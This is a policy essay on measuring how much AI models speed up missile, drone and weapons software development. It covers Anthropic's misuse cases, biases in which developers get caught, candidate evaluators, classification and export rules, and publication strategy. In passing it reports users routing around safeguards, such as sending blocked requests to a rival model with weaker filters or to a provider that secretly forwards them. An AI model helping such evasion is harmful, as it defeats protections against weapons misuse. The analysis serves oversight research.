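Some accounts of the cases go further than the evidence. In *Anthropic report*, an Axios article, Basu (2026) writes that a handful of people can now mount operations that once took legions of spies, engineers or hackers. The weapons cases don't show this for engineers, since the Yemeni rocket failed and the drone team, though small, was specialised. Anthropic says in its account of the drone tests that real actors are "successfully" using models for weapons work. They got working code, but Anthropic has not reported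 a working weapon from any of the cases.

Anthropic also says that the actors in all four development cases were writing software for hardware they already understood and had access to. This makes the cases more relevant to states than most tests on novices. It also makes it harder to estimate how much the models helped, since people who understand the hardware would probably have written some of the software without them.

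### Which developers get caught

A weapons project appears in Anthropic's account only if its developers used Claude, Anthropic noticed them, and Anthropic chose to publish the case. Each step makes the cases less representative. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel examples, not typical ones. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often weapons developers use models or how much the average developer benefits.

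Weapons developers who find a model useful are easier to detect because they use it more. Suppose 50 teams try Claude on a weapons project and it helps 10 of them. The other 40 give up within days, leaving little usage to detect. If Anthropic detects 60 per cent of the teams that continue and 5 per cent of those that give up, it will find six that benefited and two that didn't. Based on these eight teams, it would estimate that Claude helped three-quarters of weapons developers, when it helped a fifth.

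Other biases work in the opposite direction. Skilled teams are probably better at hiding what they are building, and Anthropic says of biology that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. The developers with the most to gain might therefore be missing from the observed cases. A state's main missile programme is probably missing too, because its engineers work on classified networks without access to Claude. Nobody can tell from six cases which of these biases is larger.

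The cases also involved weaker models. Anthropic says the weapons developers used only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. People with access to better models might well get further, although Opus 5 beat both Mythos models on the simulated strike test.

Anthropic has counted cases more systematically in other fields. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and matched the attackers' actions to a standard list of techniques. In biology, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity from institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Six selected weapons cases can't support that kind of analysis. If Anthropic published how many weapons projects it investigated, how many reached hardware, and how many stopped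 early, readers could tell whether the Russian team was unusual.

A count of observed developers would not show a trend by itself. Anthropic says the use of Claude for weapons software is a new category since its previous threat report in November 2025. More developers may have started using models, the models may have become good enough to be worth using, or Anthropic may have got better at finding such projects. The company has since added new filters for weapons work, which will probably push some developers to other models and reduce the number it sees, even if the total is rising.

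### Work on other models

Two of the developers had alternatives to Claude before Anthropic banned them. The Chinese user who built the air defence software had connected it to another AI model running on an internal network. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. Anthropic could see these arrangements only because the developers mentioned them or worked on them in Claude. A developer who uses only an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

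Developers who think they are using a Chinese model may be using an American one. According to CNN, a user believed to have links to the Chinese military was using Moonshot's Kimi for surveillance work, but Moonshot had secretly passed the requests to Claude. Moonshot declined to comment. Anthropic says the company forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period. Anthropic learned about the military user only because Moonshot forwarded the requests. An analyst who attributes a weapons laboratory's progress to Kimi might therefore be crediting it with some of Claude's contribution.

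Developers can also turn to another model when one refuses. In Basu's account of one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform sent requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards after Claude had blocked them. Blocking a request therefore doesn't necessarily stop the work.

Because developers have these alternatives, it is important to say what Claude is being compared with. Suppose a piece of guidance software takes ten weeks to write by hand, six with an open-weight model and five with Claude. Claude's speed-up factor is 2 compared with working by hand and 1.2 compared with the open-weight model. A defence planner estimating how fast a rival now works needs the factor of 2, while Anthropic needs the 1.2 to estimate how much a ban would slow the developer down. Here, a ban would add one week to the software work and might not delay the weapon at all.

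### Better use of the records

Google has also published some findings from its own records. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the US law firm Paul Weiss, describes Google's January 2025 report that government-backed hackers had used its Gemini model. Iranian hackers used it to research vulnerabilities and write code, and Chinese hackers used it to research US military organisations. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Google said in November 2025 that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malicious software aimed at Ukrainian targets. These disclosures show states using commercial models for hacking, not for designing weapons.

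If several companies published cases of weapons developers using their models in the same format, analysts could at least see whether developers use every model for the same tasks. Dates would be the most valuable addition. A company can see from its logs when a developer first asked for a piece of software, first reported running it on hardware, and asked a question about a failed test that led to a new version of the code. Publishing the intervals between these events in weeks would reveal little about the weapon. There would still be no comparison group, but a ministry could compare the intervals with how long its own engineers take to do similar work.

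Outside evidence could help check the dates. Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. If investigators recovered a rocket like the one the Yemeni group fired, they might be able to confirm what kind of guidance it used and roughly when it was built. For now, readers have only Anthropic's account.

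The bans could provide a rough experiment. When Anthropic bans a group that is flying test rockets, other governments may be able to see whether its flights become less frequent or fail more often. A marked slowdown would suggest that Claude had been saving the group time. If nothing changed, Claude may have made little difference, or the group may have switched to another model within a week. Anthropic would be unable to tell which, because it can no longer see the group's work after the ban.

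## Why so little is measured, and who could measure it

Anthropic found weapons developers among its users while looking for misuse, and could no longer observe them after banning them. A planned measurement needs somebody whose job is to find out how much time a model saves. As of late November 2026, none of the main public mandates for testing AI models included that job. One US taskforce can examine models' conventional military capabilities, but it hasn't published what it tests.

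### What the testers cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's covered similar risks, plus nuclear and radiological weapons and manipulation. Neither had a category for missiles, drones or sensors, and a model that helped a state finish a missile in nine years instead of twelve wouldn't cross any of their thresholds. Anthropic limited the first risk report under its rewritten safety policy to a small number of catastrophic risks, and its researchers ran the drone tests as a separate project.

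In the United States, the main official tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing, but its model assessments carry the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on demonstrable risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording doesn't exclude missiles, but CAISI has no team for them. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes teams for cyberattacks, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents, among others.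 One team runs uplift studies of how much AI raises productivity in real work, so CAISI already has staff who know the right method.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, has since renegotiated them, and signed three more in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. A trial with weapons engineers would need both the models and a classified setting. But CAISI's public tests have covered general abilities. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks covering cybersecurity,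 coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning.

CAISI also chairs the taskforce that comes closest to covering weapons development, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists conventional military capabilities in its remit alongside nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The taskforce's founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. TRAINS has not disclosed its benchmarks. It may have tested models on missile design in secret, or it may interpret "conventional military capabilities" as tasks like choosing targets, which have little to do with developing a weapon.

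President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified benchmarking process, but only for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Thirty days would be long enough for a two-week trial with engineers if the engineers, tasks and secure computers were ready beforehand. But the access comes with conditions on use, and a company that offered its model for cyber testing might not agree to a weapons trial.

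Britain has a larger testing body, but its published work doesn't cover conventional weapons either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, AI systems acting alone or escaping control, safeguards, and effects on society. The institute also runs human uplift studies, including the one CSIS cited on non-experts writing virus protocols. It estimates that AI help might cut the time needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA, from weeks to days. This estimate is rough and doesn't come from a timed comparison, and the models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Even so, this estimate is closer to a speed-up factor than anything a government tester has published about weapons.

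### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House spokeswoman it quoted praised Cairncross without confirming or denying the halt.

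The Journal reported that officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the new testing agreements. The text is still available on OrangeSlices AI, a contracting news site, which reposted it as *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Later reporting supports the Journal's account. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The article slightly overstates the halt when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research, because NIST's site has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported halt. CAISI also assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 in 2026, and all three are Chinese open-weight models, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models.

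If so, CAISI could still publish a trial of engineers using a Chinese model on unclassified tasks. The result would help planners because a rival's engineers can download the same model.

### Customers, secrets and small budgets

Governments worry that AI models will speed up their rivals' weapons programmes, but hope the models will speed up their own. The Pentagon's AI office, a founding member of TRAINS, became the Super Intelligence Office in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". An office with that mission would probably see faster missile design as a success, while CAISI's testers look for misuse. Each can easily assume that the other is responsible for measuring whether models speed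 up weapons development.

AI companies are in a similar position. If a company found that its model halved missile design time, the result would be a strong selling point to its own defence ministry but awkward to explain to everyone else.

Governments also have reasons to hide the results, whether or not a model helps. If a trial showed American engineers designing missile seekers 1.5 times faster with a particular model, a rival would learn which model to obtain and where to use it. If the trial showed no gain, the rival would learn that the Pentagon's AI spending wasn't helping with seeker design.

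A single trial would be easier to fund than a lasting programme. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Paying the 34 engineers in the trial described earlier would cost about $400,000, or 4 per cent of CAISI's budget. Secure rooms, cleared staff and the installation of models on classified computers would cost more. CAISI also has no permanent leader, and in September none of its teams was hiring.

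### How secrecy rules affect a test

US law has separate rules for nuclear weapons, for other military secrets and for weapons technology that isn't secret. An evaluator has to check every task against all of them.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, or the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, is Restricted Data unless the government has released it. It is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has reviewed it. In principle, a model on an ordinary computer could produce Restricted Data by working out an unpublished detail of a warhead, though lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches private citizens. Tests on warhead design therefore belong in secure government facilities, with people whose clearances cover Restricted Data.

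A company can still contribute. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic worked with the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US warhead programme. Together they built a filter that recognises harmful questions, with the government supplying the nuclear expertise and Anthropic the technical skill. Anthropic offers this as a model for other areas of national security. But the government would have to share or host much more for a speed-up trial, because engineers would need to spend weeks on dangerous work, whereas a filter only has to recognise dangerous questions.

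Most work on missiles, drones and sensors comes under ordinary classification instead. An authorized official decides that releasing a piece of information could damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. The basic equations of flight are public, but the distance at which a particular missile's seeker loses its target is probably classified. Engineers can work with classified information only on approved computers, so the AI company or the government has to install a copy of the model there. That takes time, so a classified trial might test a model that has already been replaced in public use.

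Officials can also classify a collection of public facts. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this when the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone, and that information itself qualifies for classification. Suppose an evaluator asks a missile office which problems in published textbooks take its engineers longest, and builds a benchmark from 200 of them. Anyone who reads the list learns which problems slow the office down. Adding a model's scores also shows which of those problems a rival could solve with the same model.

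In 1979 the government went as far as obtaining a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had put together without access to classified documents. The case concerned Restricted Data rather than the rule about collections, but the difficulty was similar. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published comparable material.

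An evaluator can lower the risk of disclosing sensitive information by having outside engineers choose the problems from civilian work, and by asking a classification officer to review the full set of problems together with the scores before publishing anything. These precautions make the benchmark less realistic. If it reveals nothing about the problems a missile office faces, it also can't show whether a model would solve them.

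Export controls apply even when nothing is secret. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data needed to design, build or repair military equipment, and showing such data to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside an American laboratory. Published research and general engineering principles taught in universities are exempt. A university with foreign doctoral students would have to keep its tasks within those exemptions or obtain licences. A model's answer could also be controlled data if it contained a detailed design for a military part, so evaluators would have to decide in advance where to store the answers and who marks them.

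CAISI avoids part of this problem because it employs only US citizens. Work with Britain has also become easier since 2024, when the United States exempted approved British and Australian organisations from many of the licences, though the exemption doesn't cover some technologies.

### Who could run a trial

The table compares possible evaluators. The entries are rough judgements, and access could change with a contract or an order from the president.

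| Evaluator | Access to models | Engineers and real tasks | Programme records | Main conflict of interest | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Best, for their own models | Few, unless a defence customer lends them | None | They sell models and lobby on AI policy | High |
| CAISI and TRAINS | Good, by voluntary agreement | Through member agencies | Through the Defense Department | White House oversight | Restricted since June 2026 |
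| Weapons laboratories | Good where companies install models | Best | Their own | They may want money for AI | Low |
| Non-profit defence research centres | Possible through Pentagon contracts | Good | Some | The Pentagon funds them | Moderate |
| GAO | None of its own | None | Best across programmes | Few, since it works for Congress | High, apart from secrets |
| UK institute with defence scientists | Good | Through the defence ministry | Through the defence ministry | It is part of the government | High for general trends |
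| Intelligence agencies, on rival states | Good for open-weight models | Their own engineers as stand-ins | Partial and indirect | Overlooking a threat costs them more than exaggerating one | Very low |
| Universities | Public versions, with filters | Volunteers on proxy tasks | None | Some take money from companies or defence ministries | High, within export rules |

CAISI and TRAINS seem best placed to run a trial, since together they have agreements with the companies, the uplift staff and the member laboratories. Their weakness is limited independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office. In November the Associated Press, citing two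 former officials, reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more prominence and money. A measured speed-up in American missile development would be politically valuable, which makes pressure to influence the result more likely.

Outside centres could take over the measuring. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the executive order for letting the director of the NSA both set the cyber standard and decide which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded non-profit research centres assess the standards instead, and names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres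 have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu's proposal concerns cyber tests, but most of its reasoning also applies to weapons engineering, except the argument about independence. Independence from AI companies' money matters most when the result could delay a company's release. In a weapons trial the Pentagon has more at stake than the companies do, because it buys the models and runs the programmes, and it also funds these centres. A centre would be taking a risk if it reported no speed-up in a programme that its main sponsor championed.

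The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already collects schedules from the most expensive US weapons programmes and has often published findings unwelcome to the Pentagon. It doesn't run engineering experiments, however. It can recommend that programmes record their AI use but can't order them to, though Congress could.

Measuring the speedup is hardest for a U.S. intelligence agency studying a rival, because it can't assign the rival's engineers to work with or without a model. It could give the rival's open-weight model to American engineers and time them on tasks like the rival's. This would measure how much the model helps engineers with American training and software, which may be more or less than it helps the rival's own.

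Universities can publish almost everything, but the companies' filters may distort their results. Anthropic concedes that its new weapons filters will make mistakes, because the same engineering has civilian and military uses. If a filter blocked an engineer's question about a research rocket, the engineer would lose time and the trial would understate the help that an unfiltered model could give. Researchers would need to count refusals or arrange unfiltered access for a small group.

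The Pentagon has particular difficulty getting access to Anthropic's models. The two fell out in early 2026 over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military use of Claude. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began to lead CAISI, which tests AI models, and the Journal reported that some officials linked this to the administration's feud with the company.

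A trial run by the Pentagon might therefore leave Claude out, which would be a serious omission because foreign weapons developers have already used it. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI and its work with the nuclear laboratories offer other ways to include it. CAISI could supervise the part of the trial that uses Claude while a defence centre runs the same tasks with other companies' models. Both would have to use the same instructions and marking, or differences between the sites could look like differences between the models.

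No evaluator in the table has everything needed. The most promising arrangement would have a defence research centre run the experiment, CAISI supply models and check the statistics, a weapons laboratory lend engineers, and GAO follow the programme records. This would take longer to organise than a single company's test, but it would make it harder for any one participant to steer the result.

### A trial at three levels of secrecy

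The evaluators could run the same experiment on open proxy tasks and then on classified tasks, and finally compare the results with logged dates from real programmes. Each kind of evidence would make up for a weakness in the others.

The open trial would use proxy tasks such as checking a satellite's structure for vibration or working out why a civilian engine failed a test. Experienced engineers from companies that also build weapons would do the tasks, which would be randomly assigned to be done with or without a model. A university or research centre could repeat the trial for every major model and publish nearly all of it, keeping some tasks hidden so that developers can't train models on the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform with a similar feature, which provides exclusive data for grading models.

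Cleared engineers in a weapons laboratory would then do real classified tasks under the same rules, to test how well the open trial predicts the secret one. The speedup measured in the open trial could be too high, because classified software is often old and poorly documented, and models have not been trained on it. It could be too low if civilian engineers have better ordinary software than cleared engineers do, since a model adds less when good tools already exist.

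Suppose a model speeds up work by a factor of 1.5 on the open tasks and 1.25 on the classified ones, and the next model reaches 2 on the open tasks. The new model should reach 1.67 on classified work if the classified factor is always five-sixths of the open one, but only 1.46 if the classified gain is a constant share of the open gain on a logarithmic scale. One comparison can't show which relationship holds, so the evaluators would need to run the classified trial at least twice before relying on the open one alone. After that, they could reserve the expensive classified trial for models that do much better than their predecessors on the open tasks.

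Logged dates from live programmes would show whether completing tasks faster also shortens programme stages. GAO or a research centre would collect these dates from offices that receive the model in random order.

Differences between the levels would be informative. If cleared engineers wrote software 1.5 times faster and the design stage became 1.1 times faster, Amdahl's law would explain the gap if software tasks took up about 27 per cent of the stage. If the evaluators found from the logs that these tasks took up 60 per cent, the stage should have become 1.25 times faster, and they would have to find out why it had not. Reviews might have grown longer, or managers might have moved the engineers to another missile.

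The open trial could produce a result within months, but getting one from the programme logs would take years. Officials who need an early answer would have to use the open trial's result, adjust it downward by a rough estimate, and state how uncertain that adjustment is.

### What could be published

The UK AI Security Institute publishes trends in what models can do while withholding the details of its high-risk tasks. Evaluators of weapons engineering could likewise publish the number of engineers and tasks, the broad type of work, the name of the model, how they assigned tasks and judged quality, and the range in which the speed-up factor falls. Because that factor is a ratio, it doesn't reveal how long the work took with or without the model. They could withhold the tasks, the individual results and the name of the weapon.

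Publishing a band such as "1.1 to 1.5" instead of a precise figure would hide less from readers than it seems to. With 170 tasks in each group and the spread assumed earlier, a trial that measured a factor of 1.3 would have an interval from about 1.14 to 1.48, so the precise figure would mostly add false confidence.

The harder problem is deciding when to publish. If a ministry released only results below 1.5, a rival would infer from its silence that the latest result was higher. If it released only impressive results, readers would get a flattering picture of AI and of the ministry's engineers. Publishing on a fixed timetable, in bands chosen in advance, would avoid both problems. The evaluators could also give their plan to GAO or a congressional committee before the trial, so that somebody outside the ministry could ask about any missing results.

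Even a band gives away some information, and a series of bands shows a trend. If officials find this unacceptable, they could publish only the open results and give the classified ones to legislators and allies with the right clearances. Outsiders would then lack the correction that shows how far to trust the open figure, but they would still know more than they do now.

### The case against measuring at all

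Testing models on weapons tasks could help the people it is meant to monitor, because a simulator built for the tests can also train models. In Simonds's rocket experiments, a small model trained in a simulator surpassed an experienced human. This is a good reason to keep any realistic missile simulator private.

Publishing the results could also help rival weapons developers, even if the tasks are withheld. Anthropic's misuse cases show that weapons developers are already finding out for themselves what models can do, but they may be wrong about where models help them. In METR's first trial, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Results from a careful trial would correct a rival's mistakes of this kind. Evaluators should therefore be most reluctant to publish results for individual kinds of work, which would show a rival where to put its engineers,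 and less reluctant to publish one broad figure.

A large published speed-up might also encourage a race. Pruet and colleagues argue that fear of an opponent's sudden lead can be dangerous even if the lead never appears, and an official figure of 2 would give people a specific number to fear. But that danger is also a reason to measure, because planners without measurements rely on claims such as the 300-fold speed-up reported for Chinese warship design, which are usually much larger than anything a controlled trial has found. If the true figure for a weapons programme is closer to 1.1, publishing it would reduce that fear. If it is 2, governments would have a real problem and want to know early, though they might prefer to discuss it privately with rivals before publishing it.

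Promising to publish a trial's findings, whatever the result, carries some risk of alarm. The open trial limits that risk because rival governments could repeat it with their own engineers and check the result. They would have little reason to believe a classified figure they couldn't check.

Anthropic says it will be crucial for its researchers to develop tests that give early warning of AI advances in military fields, including undersea and space warfare. A company can start with simulations, but it has no weapons engineers whose work it can time and no missile programme to follow. If governments leave the work to companies, most of the warnings will be about what models can do, and planners will still have to guess how many months the models save in weapons development.
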